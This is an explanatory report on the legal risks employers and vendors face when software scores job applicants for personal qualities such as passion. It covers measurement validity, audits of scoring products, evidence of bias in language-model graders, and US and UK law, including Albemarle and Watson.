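# Legal risks of vendor scores for personal qualities in automated hiring

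## How vendors score personal qualities, and the areas of law involved

A trait score is a number, label or rank that an outside company, the vendor, gives a job applicant for a personal quality such as passion, respect or integrity. The employer uses the score to choose whom to interview or hire. Employers have bought written personality tests for decades. Newer products also use recorded interviews, computer games and chatbot conversations, and they can grade thousands of applicants before anyone at the employer looks at an application. Applicants and regulators have challenged such scores under several bodies of law, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

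Surveys measure AI use in recruiting generally and do not report trait scores separately. SHRM, a US association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Much of that use is for routine work such as scheduling interviews, so the share buying trait scores is presumably smaller. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that 39% of the North American employers in its benchmark research used AI to screen, match or rank applications, which is closer to trait scoring. Those employers chose to take part and may not be typical.

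### From an answer to a score

Dana, an invented applicant, applies for a front-desk job at a hotel chain. The chain's vendor gives her 2 out of 5 for "passion", and she never gets an interview.

Scoring starts with material about the candidate. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Its *Key findings* chapter lists what they fed into their software: CVs and written applications, behaviour games, psychometric tests (standardised questionnaires about habits and attitudes) and interview transcripts. Some used software to predict a candidate's personality type from the language, tone and content of their speech. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection on video. A few vendors elsewhere have used social-media posts. Dana recorded spoken answers to five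 questions on her laptop, including one about why she wanted to work in hotels.

Software cannot measure passion directly from that recording, so a conventional model needs past examples that already have an answer attached, which engineers call a label. Suppose the vendor has recordings of *n* people, where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s recording and *y*ᵢ is that person's label. Training adjusts a formula *f* until the average of (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² across all *n* people is as small as the vendor can get it. Dana's score is *f* applied to her own recording, so it predicts the label she would have received.

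What Dana's 2 means therefore depends largely on where the labels came from. If they are supervisors' ratings of current staff, the 2 predicts that a supervisor would rate her low. If they record whom the chain hired in the past, it means that she does not much resemble those people. If the vendor paid strangers to watch clips and rate the speakers, it estimates the impression she would make on them. Any of these might be related to passion, but a vendor would have to show that.

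A vendor that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, doesn't need the labels. The vendor writes a rubric that describes what a 1 or a 5 looks like and instructs the model to grade each answer against it. The model's output settles anything the rubric leaves vague. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reproduces this arrangement in an experiment. Each prompt contains an interview question, an answer, a five-point rubric and the evaluation categories, and the model returns ratings with its reasoning.

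Vendors often combine several trait scores into one "fit" score. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the recruiter sets the weights for features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful. Say Dana scores 2 for passion, 4 for resourcefulness and 5 for adaptability, and the hotel gives passion half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Her fit score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25, which is below the pass mark of 3.5. With equal weights she would have scored 3.67 and passed. Her rejection results from both the vendor's score for passion and the hotel's settings, which is one reason the vendor and the hotel can end up arguing over who is responsible.

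### The cut-off and the recruiter

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Trait scores are used mainly in screening. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a typical case. The tool emails a pre-written rejection to everyone below the pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the people at the top, then reject the others without considering every application. Dana, who scored 3.25, gets the rejection email without anyone at the hotel having heard her answers.

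Some employers ask managers to review every candidate. In one ICO case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards this as rubber-stamping. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

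Dana may not find out what happened. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed described the tools only in general terms, pointed to another company's privacy policy, or did both.

One company in the ICO's examples uses a personality assessment because it receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and believes the assessment treats people without work experience more fairly than a CV would. Members of the public whom the ICO surveyed were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs but warier of online behavioural assessments.

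### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the same person gets the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Testers commonly check it by scoring a group twice and comparing the results, which is known as test-retest reliability. If Dana gave the same answers on Tuesday and got a 3 for passion, her fit score would rise to 3.75 and she would pass. A one-point change can therefore alter the result for an applicant near the cut-off.

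Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named quality or as a predictor of job performance. A program that gave every applicant a 2 would be perfectly reliable but would give the hotel no information about them. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that if a measure is valid, people whose scores differ should also differ in the quality itself.

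Much of the current vocabulary comes from Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, who brought measurement theory from the social sciences to computer systems. The theory separates the construct, meaning the unobservable quality, from its operationalisation, meaning the procedure that turns it into a number. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of search rankings that follows their framework, gives "teacher quality" as an example of a construct. "Passion" is another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, lists several kinds of evidence within the same framework, and each of them raises a practical question about Dana:

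- Content validity: do five recorded answers cover everything the hotel means by passion, including how someone behaves at the end of a night shift?
- Convergent validity: does the score agree with other measures of passion, such as what her last manager would say?
- Discriminant validity: does the score also capture something else, such as fluency or a good microphone?
- Predictive validity: do people who score 4 turn out to be better receptionists than people who score 2?

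The first two are hard to answer for a quality with no agreed definition. One hotel manager may use "passion" to mean cheerfulness, and another may use it to mean willingness to work late. A vendor can show that its scores match its own raters, but the raters had to guess at the meaning too. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated interviews, argues that consistency with human ratings does not by itself establish that the candidate's answer justifies the recommendation. It also distinguishes failing to demonstrate a competence from demonstrating poor practice. Dana may have given a short, factual answer that contained no evidence about her enthusiasm either way, but a five-point scale with no "cannot tell" option records that as a 2.

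A vendor can avoid defining passion by testing only whether its score predicts job outcomes. If high scorers stay longer or get better reviews from guests, the employer has a reason to use the score, whatever it is called. This defence is respectable, but it needs outcome data from the job in question, and it supports a forecast of length of service or guest reviews, not the conclusion that Dana lacks passion.

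Human interviewers have the same trouble with the word, and they are also inconsistent. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the research, notes that algorithms could reduce bias in human judgement and consider unusual candidates whom a hurried recruiter would skip. It also warns that an appearance of objectivity can end up "legitimizing ill-defined quantities", and singles out personality prediction for extra scrutiny. A recruiter's opinion that a candidate is "not passionate" looks like a measurement when it is printed as 2/5 and applied to 10,000 people.

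### How a score can reflect accent, disability, age or culture

A vendor can delete age, ethnicity and disability from its data and still produce scores that vary with them, because other inputs carry the same information. A graduation year indicates rough age. Slower reactions in a timed game may come from age or from a condition affecting the hands. A stammer lengthens pauses, which lowers the score if the formula treats quick speech as enthusiasm. Speech-recognition software may garble an unfamiliar accent, so the grading model receives a muddled transcript of a clear answer. The training labels can have the same effect. If supervisors rated older staff as less passionate, a model trained on those ratings will tend to repeat the pattern.

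A candidate's culture can affect their score through phrasing alone. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate anonymised interview transcripts from India and the UK on four job-relevant measures, and told it not to speculate about the candidate's identity. The Indian transcripts scored significantly lower on all four. Different people gave the answers, so some of the gap could come from what they said, but the researchers interpret it as a possible preference for Western styles of speech. The experiment in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* isolates style more directly. Each model scored confident and hedged versions of ten-question interviews, in 20 runs per condition, and the models consistently gave the hedged versions lower marks. If people from Dana's background tend to say "I think I'd enjoy it" where others say "I'd love it", that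 habit lowers their scores.

The evidence on accent is weaker. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested how helpful the replies of models that take speech directly were to speakers with different accents. Accent had no significant overall effect across 2,880 ratings, but in one model the average gap between the best-served accent (Southern British) and the worst-served (Eastern European) reached 0.59 points. The study shows that accent can affect such a model's output, but because it did not involve hiring, it doesn't show how much accent would change a trait score.

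### The areas of law

Discrimination law in the United States recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. Lawyers usually begin an impact claim by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass a given stage of hiring. If 60 of 100 white applicants clear the hotel's cut-off and 30 of 100 Black applicants do, the second rate is half the first. The dispute then turns to whether the score is related closely enough to the job, which makes its validity a legal question. These laws cover employers and employment agencies, and the parties in *Mobley v. Workday* dispute how far they also cover vendors.

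The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, declared the disparate-impact provisions of the main employment discrimination statute unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces it, interprets and applies them. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The department's examples of acceptable practices include aptitude tests and SAT scores but not personality ratings. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which have set out since 1978 how employers can show that a selection test is job-related. The National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date, and Law360 reported in October 2026 that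 the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts, and the statute remains in force. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), in the Daily Report, advises employers that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines.

Disability law protects individuals as well as groups, so an applicant with a stammer may have a claim even if disabled applicants as a whole pass at the usual rate. The legal issues are whether the test screens out someone who could do the job, whether the employer offered a reasonable accommodation such as an untimed version, and whether the questions amount to a medical examination, which US law forbids before a job offer. The employer has these duties even when a vendor designs and runs the test.

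Consumer-reporting law includes the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), which governs reports on people used for credit, insurance, employment and similar purposes. A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, for a purpose such as employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to third parties. If Dana's score is a consumer report, the hotel needs her written permission to obtain it and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it, and the vendor must let her dispute errors. She would not have to prove bias. The dispute in *Kistler v. Eightfold* is whether a vendor's score is a consumer report.

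The law on deceptive marketing, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces nationally, applies to what a vendor says about its product. If the vendor told the hotel that its software "measures passion without bias", the vendor needs evidence for that claim. The risk falls mainly on the vendor, though an employer that repeats the claim to applicants may share it. Vendors' public statements can lack detail. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reviewed the claims and practices of 18 assessment vendors in 2019 and left out five others that disclosed too little to classify.

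Data-protection law covers the use of personal information, whether or not anyone suffers discrimination. The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. A trait score is a form of profiling, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* describes as analysing a candidate's personality, behaviour, interests and habits. Stricter rules apply to solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU prohibits these decisions, with some exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 the UK has allowed them more widely, as the ICO's *Introduction* explains, as long as the employer lets people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A recruiter who set the weights months earlier does not count as human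 involvement in Dana's rejection. Most of the employers that spoke to the ICO thought these rules did not apply to them, but the ICO judged that 16 of the 37 it contacted were probably making such decisions. Whoever decides why and how to use the data has the heaviest duties. This is usually the employer, but it can also be a vendor that reuses applicants' data for its own purposes. Japan regulates the use of personal information under a separate statute.

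Finally, some legislatures have written laws specifically for automated hiring. These laws tend to impose duties that apply before anyone complains, such as telling applicants about the software, auditing selection rates or keeping records. They may bind employers, vendors or both. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. In the United States, SHRM counted 19 states with AI laws or regulations affecting employers or employment as of February 2026, and 57% of the HR professionals it surveyed in those states did not know about them.

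## What tests of personality-scoring software found

Humantic AI and Crystal sell software that infers personality from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80–100% and Crystal advertised 80%, but both gave few details of how they had calculated these figures. Rhea, Markey and colleagues bought subscriptions to both products and ran their own tests for *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022).

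### Same person, different file

The researchers collected CVs and social-media profiles from 94 graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics at New York University. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted each student's material to the software in several forms. Both products score people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, under a scheme called DiSC. DiSC's publisher advises against using it to screen job applicants. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits that most personality researchers use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

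The team compared two sets of scores using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means both sets rank the students in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For a test that decides people's futures, the team set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable level, both long-standing benchmarks in psychological testing. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits.

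| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | above 0.98 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same CV, a month later | identical | above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

With Crystal, two students' steadiness scores went from about 30 to about 60 when the CV was a PDF instead of plain text. Two other students' scores moved the opposite way. Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but when a CV contained a LinkedIn link, it appeared to ignore the CV and score the LinkedIn profile instead. It also linked each personality profile to the email address on the CV, so when the researchers later submitted a page that was blank except for that address, it returned the same profile. In one case,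 it attached a student's profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

Some of the low correlations have ordinary explanations. People edit their LinkedIn profiles over eight months, and Humantic AI scored the CVs with and without links about four months apart. The −0.31 to 0.30 range comes from only 27 students. Crystal's comparison of CVs with LinkedIn profiles avoids the timing problem, because the team ran both on the same day. CVs and profiles contain different text, but both vendors let employers rank a candidate scored from one against a candidate scored from the other, which makes sense only if the source has little effect on the score.

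The audit covered the versions on sale in 2020 and 2021, and it did not test the "job fit" scores or follow anyone through to a hiring decision. It tested only reliability, so Crystal's identical results a month apart do not show that the software measured anyone's steadiness.

Journalists have run similar checks. A Gizmodo reporter tried Predictim's ratings of babysitters, and in 2021 the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from Retorio, whose founders had told Munich Startup that a short application video was enough to recognise important personality traits reliably. The broadcaster's journalists filmed an actress with different clothes and accessories. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf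 in the background also affected the scores.

Retorio responded by comparing its assessment to a normal job interview. One of its customers, quoted on downes.ca, similarly asked whether people are "a better or worse judge of character". The question is reasonable because interviewers notice glasses too, but putting on glasses does not make anyone less conscientious, so the change in score can't have measured conscientiousness. The test shows that accessories could change Retorio's scores, but it doesn't show how large the effect was for applicants in general. Retorio has since presented its product as a training platform, while still describing its use in pre-screening.

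### Agreement with raters

Academic psychologists have tested automated video interviews, in which software scores candidates' recorded answers, more thoroughly than they have CV tools. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested a ready-made tool in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*. They found no evidence that its extraversion or conscientiousness scores were valid, and its neuroticism scores were related to other ratings in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

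Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) then built their own software, described in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. They collected 1,073 mock interviews from students and online workers in three samples, each with different questions. Participants rated their own Big Five traits, and observers rated them from the recordings. The team used the participants' words, voices and faces to train one set of models to predict the self-ratings and another to predict the observers' ratings. They then tested each model on the samples it had not been trained on.

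The models trained on self-ratings failed, with average correlations below 0.10. Those trained on observers' ratings averaged 0.37. They did best on extraversion, at 0.64, a closer match than two human observers typically reached with each other. When 99 other people took two interviews each, the observer-trained scores from the first and second interviews correlated 0.50 on average. The correlation was 0.70 for extraversion but only 0.23 for emotional stability. These retest correlations are all well below the 0.90 that Rhea and colleagues required, though a second interview is a harder test than resubmitting a file because people tell different stories.

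*Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, describes the results as some evidence of validity for scores from models trained on observers' ratings. That seems fair for extraversion and, to a lesser extent, conscientiousness. For emotional stability, models trained on different samples produced scores that correlated 0.05 across the two interviews, so an applicant's score for that trait would depend mainly on which model the vendor had trained.

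The most favourable results come from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, which sells automated interviews. The recordings came from real applicants, who were scored on 15 "competencies", including dependability, composure and team orientation. Thirty evaluators, trained with examples of weak and strong answers, supplied the ratings used as labels. The software used only the applicants' words, partly because earlier research had found that some facial models work less well on darker skin. Its scores correlated 0.66 with the evaluators' ratings. When applicants took another interview covering the same competency, on average 44 days later, their two scores correlated 0.72.

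### Why agreement does not show that a trait was measured

A model trained to copy raters will copy whatever the raters responded to. Take the "passion" score of Dana, the hotel applicant, and suppose that raters respond partly to passion and partly to fluent delivery:

*R* = 0.3*P* + 0.7*D* + *e*

Here *R* is the raters' score, *P* is passion, *D* is delivery and *e* is random error. Suppose that passion and delivery are unrelated, and that *P*, *D* and *R* each have a variance of 1. A program that scored only delivery would then correlate 0.70 with the raters, slightly better than HireVue's software did with its evaluators, but its correlation with passion would be zero. The numbers are invented, but a program can correlate highly with raters and still measure the wrong thing entirely.

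The cues behind the real models' scores are less worrying, though still ambiguous. In all three of Hickman and colleagues' samples, people scored higher on extraversion if they said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied their smiling, all plausible signs of an extravert. Conscientiousness scores rose with longer answers and longer words and fell with words such as "OK" and "yes". That might reflect careful preparation, but it might equally reflect education or an interviewee's first language.

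The observers' ratings are a weak standard. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 on average with people's self-reports, and even for extraversion the figure was 0.33. Self-reports are flawed too, because applicants can exaggerate and an observer may see things that the person does not. Hickman and colleagues treat both as imperfect sources. If two reasonable ways of assessing conscientiousness barely agree, a score that matches one of them may still be wrong about who is conscientious.

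The interview questions also matter. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, point out that a candidate's story about organising a team project might count as extraversion in one interview scheme and conscientiousness in another. They built a system that shows three language models examples rated by humans under one scheme, then asks them to score people interviewed under another. In tests on two datasets, one of 644 people and one of 677, the system reduced the average squared error by 43.8% when applying examples from one scheme to the other and by 17.0% in the reverse direction, compared with the best alternative method. This is a real technical improvement, but the error still measures how far the scores are from human ratings.

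A better check is whether the software measures each quality separately. In HireVue's data, the software's scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 on average, not far below the 0.66 correlation between the software's scores and the evaluators' ratings for the same competency. Communication was the extreme case, as the software's communication scores correlated more strongly with its scores for other competencies than with the evaluators' ratings of communication. Someone who speaks clearly may therefore score well on every competency. Liff and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and note that earlier studies found the same problem, sometimes worse, in human interviewers.

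### Job performance and the human alternative

Few studies have tested whether interview scores predict performance at work. Hickman and colleagues could compare their scores only with students' self-reported grades and test results. In one sample, scores from models trained on observers' ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in high-school grades and at most 2% of the variation in college grades.

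Liff and colleagues compared interview scores with the job performance of 1,124 people at five organisations, using measures such as customer-satisfaction surveys for call-centre staff and supervisors' ratings for maintenance workers. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27, with an average of 0.24. For comparison, they cited a review of 105 earlier results, in which structured interviews scored by people had an average correlation of 0.32.

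Neither correlation is large. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 means that the higher scorer of two people picked at random will be the better performer about 58% of the time. At 0.32, the figure is about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Such small advantages can be worth having across thousands of hires, but they are weak grounds for judging any one applicant.

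The industrial psychologists defend these tools by comparing them with what employers would otherwise do. In a structured interview, everyone answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer marks each answer against a written scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation, and the interviewer's first impression can decide it. Liff and colleagues cite research in which interviewers agreed far more when they sat on the same panel (0.74) than when they saw the candidate separately (0.44). They also cite a study in which people's scores for the same candidates a year apart correlated only 0.26 to 0.30. The software's 0.72 looks much better, but its interviews were only weeks apart.

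Hickman argues in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* that automated interviews are potentially more consistent, and that they let more applicants show their skills and "passion for the position" than a process that relies on CVs. This supports interviewing more applicants, but it doesn't show that software can score their passion. The 15 HireVue competencies include neither passion nor respect; the closest is probably "drive for results and initiative".

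Much of the advantage also comes from the structure, which an employer can adopt without buying software. The software mainly adds speed. Liff and colleagues calculate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save 12,500 hours of evaluators' time. They did not have people score the interviews at the five organisations, so comparing 0.24 with 0.32 means comparing different studies of different jobs. They also did not test their software against unstructured interviews. The results make it plausible that a carefully built automated interview predicts performance nearly as well as a structured human one, but they provide little evidence about a product that another vendor has built with less care.

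### Differences between groups

Liff and colleagues found small differences in average scores by sex, race and age. The largest gap was 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) in the training data and 0.20 among people at the organisations. The gaps were small partly because the training method penalised the model for them, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. The researchers had no record of race for applicants in the training data, so they used software to guess it from video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87%.

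Small gaps in average scores can still matter when few people pass. Suppose one group scores 0.20 standard deviations below another on average, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If 20% of the higher-scoring group passes the cut-off, about 15% of the lower-scoring group does, which is roughly three-quarters of the higher group's rate. An employer therefore needs to check selection rates at its own cut-off, even when the vendor's averages differ little between groups.

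Language models have made trait scoring cheaper, and most newer bias research is about them. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, the experiment on hedged answers, covered seven models. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5, while hedged answers with equivalent content averaged 2.61, about a fifth lower. The models also recommended rejection more often after hedged interviews, and their feedback often cited missing detail that the confident versions lacked too. The researchers connect this to sex discrimination because women hedge more. But the interview study they cite found 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, so the penalty would probably create a much smaller score gap between average men and women than the experiment found between confident and hedged answers.

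*Invisible Filters*, the comparison of Indian and UK interviews, found that the amount of hedging in the real transcripts had no significant relationship with the score, but the country did. UK transcripts scored 0.44 points higher on "hireability" even after the researchers allowed for hedging, vocabulary and sentence length. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, also gave the Indian transcripts lower scores on three of the four measures. However, the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe.

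In a cleaner test that changed only the name, the same researchers gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight names that signalled different combinations of sex, caste and region. Caste and region made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores, and a small effect of sex disappeared on closer analysis. *Invisible Filters* also cites work on CV screening by Wilson and Caliskan, who found that language models disadvantaged Black and female-associated names on otherwise identical CVs. These findings are compatible because they come from different countries and tasks, and a name may affect scores less in a long interview than at the top of a CV. Passing a name test on one product therefore does not show that a vendor's next product will pass.

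The evidence on accent is still indirect. *The Voice Behind the Words* studied how helpfully speech models reply to different speakers. A judging model most often picked the replies to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents as the worst, in 52 and 45 of 238 comparisons respectively, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

*When AI Should Not Decide* proposes that software defer to a person when an answer contains too little evidence, which might help candidates whose manner of speaking hides what they know. A simpler scoring-only method had a disagreement rate of 1.95%, lower than that of the proposed procedure, but it reached a recommendation in only 71.30% of cases.

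Disability is the largest gap in the testing, since Liff and colleagues reported differences by sex, race and age but not by disability. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that hiring should separate the way people speak from their competence, and recommends standard questions as one way to do so, but it did not test any scoring software. It also cites research showing that candidates often hide or play down a speech difference because they fear discrimination. A vendor that relies on applicants to declare a stammer will therefore miss many of the people whose scores it most needs to check.

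## Albemarle and Watson: discrimination law on vague judgements of character

American courts dealt with vague opinions about who was a good worker long before software produced them. These cases arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A North Carolina power company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test to get certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The Court wrote that an employer's tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

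### Supervisors' rankings in *Albemarle*

Unlike the employer in *Griggs*, which had no real evidence that its tests worked, the employer in the Supreme Court case *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) had a study of its tests. Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 workers and had reserved some skilled lines of work for white employees until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer into those lines if they passed two tests, one of nonverbal intelligence and one of verbal ability. Few passed. The company did not require white employees already in high-ranking jobs to pass the tests, and a number of them could not.

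Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. It covered 105 employees, four of them Black. Two supervisors, who did not know the test scores, compared each employee with every co-worker in the same group of jobs and decided which one "did a better job". The psychologist then correlated the scores with the average of the two supervisors' rankings. Some of the correlations were statistically significant, and the trial judge accepted them as proof that the tests were job-related.

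The Supreme Court called the supervisors' instruction "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". One supervisor could have ranked people on speed and another on how well they got along with the crew, and nobody could tell afterwards. The Court had no way to determine whether the rankings reflected anything the company legitimately needed. The results were also inconsistent. The nonverbal test correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work. The verbal test came in two supposedly interchangeable forms, but in four groups of jobs only one form produced a significant correlation.

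The objection to the rankings also applies to a model trained on similar ones. Suppose the hotel chain that rejected Dana asked its supervisors to rate current staff from 1 to 5 for passion, and the vendor trained its software on those ratings. The vendor then reports a correlation of 0.70 between the software's scores and new ratings from the same supervisors. Albemarle used its rankings only to check tests that somebody else had designed, but the vendor uses the ratings both to build the score and to check it, so any confusion about what "passion" means affects both stages.

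*Albemarle* does not rule out supervisors' ratings. The Court applied an earlier version of the present EEOC guidelines, which allowed such ratings if the employer fully described the behaviour it wanted to predict, kept the rating forms and instructions as evidence, and examined the ratings for bias. A vendor could, for example, ask supervisors how often a receptionist stays with a guest's complaint until someone resolves it. HireVue's trained evaluators worked much more carefully than Albemarle's supervisors. But the guidelines also let an employer use a test for an unstudied job only if that job did not differ significantly from the one studied, which is awkward for a vendor that sells the same passion score to hotels, banks and warehouses.

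The Court also held that workers can recover back pay without showing that the employer acted in bad faith. An employer that sincerely believed a vendor's sales material could still owe wages to the people it turned away.

### Loyalty, ambition and tact in *Watson*

*Griggs* and *Albemarle* both involved written tests, so they left open whether an employer could avoid disparate-impact claims by relying on a manager's hunch instead. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, sought four promotions to supervisory posts and lost each one to a white applicant. The bank had no precise criteria and relied on the judgement of white supervisors who knew the candidates. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees can also bring disparate-impact claims against subjective or discretionary promotion systems. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that a practice adopted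 without discriminatory motive may work in the same way as intentional discrimination. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the bank had broken the law.

The justices disagreed about how an employer could defend such a system. The bank had warned that standardised tests cannot accurately measure qualities such as common sense, ambition, loyalty and tact, and that employers would adopt quotas to avoid being sued. O'Connor took the warning seriously, but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion, so it is a plurality view and not a holding. She wrote that many jobs clearly require personal qualities that nobody has thought suitable for standardised testing, and that employers would often find subjective criteria easier to justify than tests. She added that employers did not always need a formal validation study.

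Justice Harry Blackmun objected that employers should not escape liability by "articulating vague, inoffensive-sounding subjective criteria". Zuckerman Law, a US law firm, still cites this passage against such criteria. The American Psychological Association also thought the bank's position too pessimistic. In its *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amicus Curiae*, it described ways to validate interviews and rating scales and argued that the bank's procedures did not meet accepted standards.

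The plurality sympathized with employers that have to judge qualities no test can measure. A vendor of trait scores claims to have such a test, so an employer that buys the scores loses much of the benefit of O'Connor's argument. It would struggle to convince a court that passion is too subtle to validate if it had rejected hundreds of people for scoring 2 out of 5 on it.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made it harder to challenge managers' discretion on behalf of a very large group. The suit was brought for about 1.5 million women over pay and promotion decisions that Walmart had left to local managers. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that their claims had too little in common because managers in thousands of stores had used their discretion in different ways. Individual employees could still bring claims under *Watson*. The majority also accepted that people could sue as a class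 over a biased test that a company gave to all of them. This helps applicants scored by software, because one formula with one pass mark is much more uniform than thousands of managers' opinions. An employer that lets each site choose its own weights has a better argument against a class action.

### The three steps of proof

Congress wrote the present procedure into Title VII in 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had made workers prove that an employer's justification was inadequate. Congress shifted that burden to the employer. A claim that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

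1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply to Dana's hotel chain, which rejects everyone who scores below 3 for passion. If 300 men and 135 women pass, the selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. The ratio would have reached 0.80 if nine more women had passed.

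The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so lawyers also test whether chance could explain the gap. Altogether 435 of the 800 applicants passed, a proportion *p* of about 0.544. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, the gap between their rates would typically vary by one standard error:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/500 + 1/300)] ≈ 0.036

The actual gap of 0.15 is about 4.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in fewer than one in 20,000 applicant groups of this size. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard errors as enough to doubt that chance explains it.

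The two measures can disagree. If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be less than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a third of the time. If 60% of 5,000 men and 54% of 5,000 women had passed, the ratio would be 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap would be about six standard errors.

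Chance is an implausible explanation for the hotel's figures, but they do not show that the hotel meant to exclude women or that the score is wrong about any particular woman. There could also be other causes. If the men had more hotel experience to talk about, that could explain some of the gap, so Dana's lawyers would want to compare men and women with similar backgrounds. Their task would still be easier than that of the workers in *Wards Cove*, who relied on the racial make-up of two different sets of jobs, because here the hotel's own pass mark removed 165 women. If the hotel had combined passion with other traits in a way that nobody could separate, the statute would let Dana challenge the whole process as one practice.

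The hotel would then have to justify the score. Evidence that it predicts guests' reviews of receptionists would help considerably, but evidence that it matches supervisors' ratings on undefined criteria would face the objection the Court raised in *Albemarle*.

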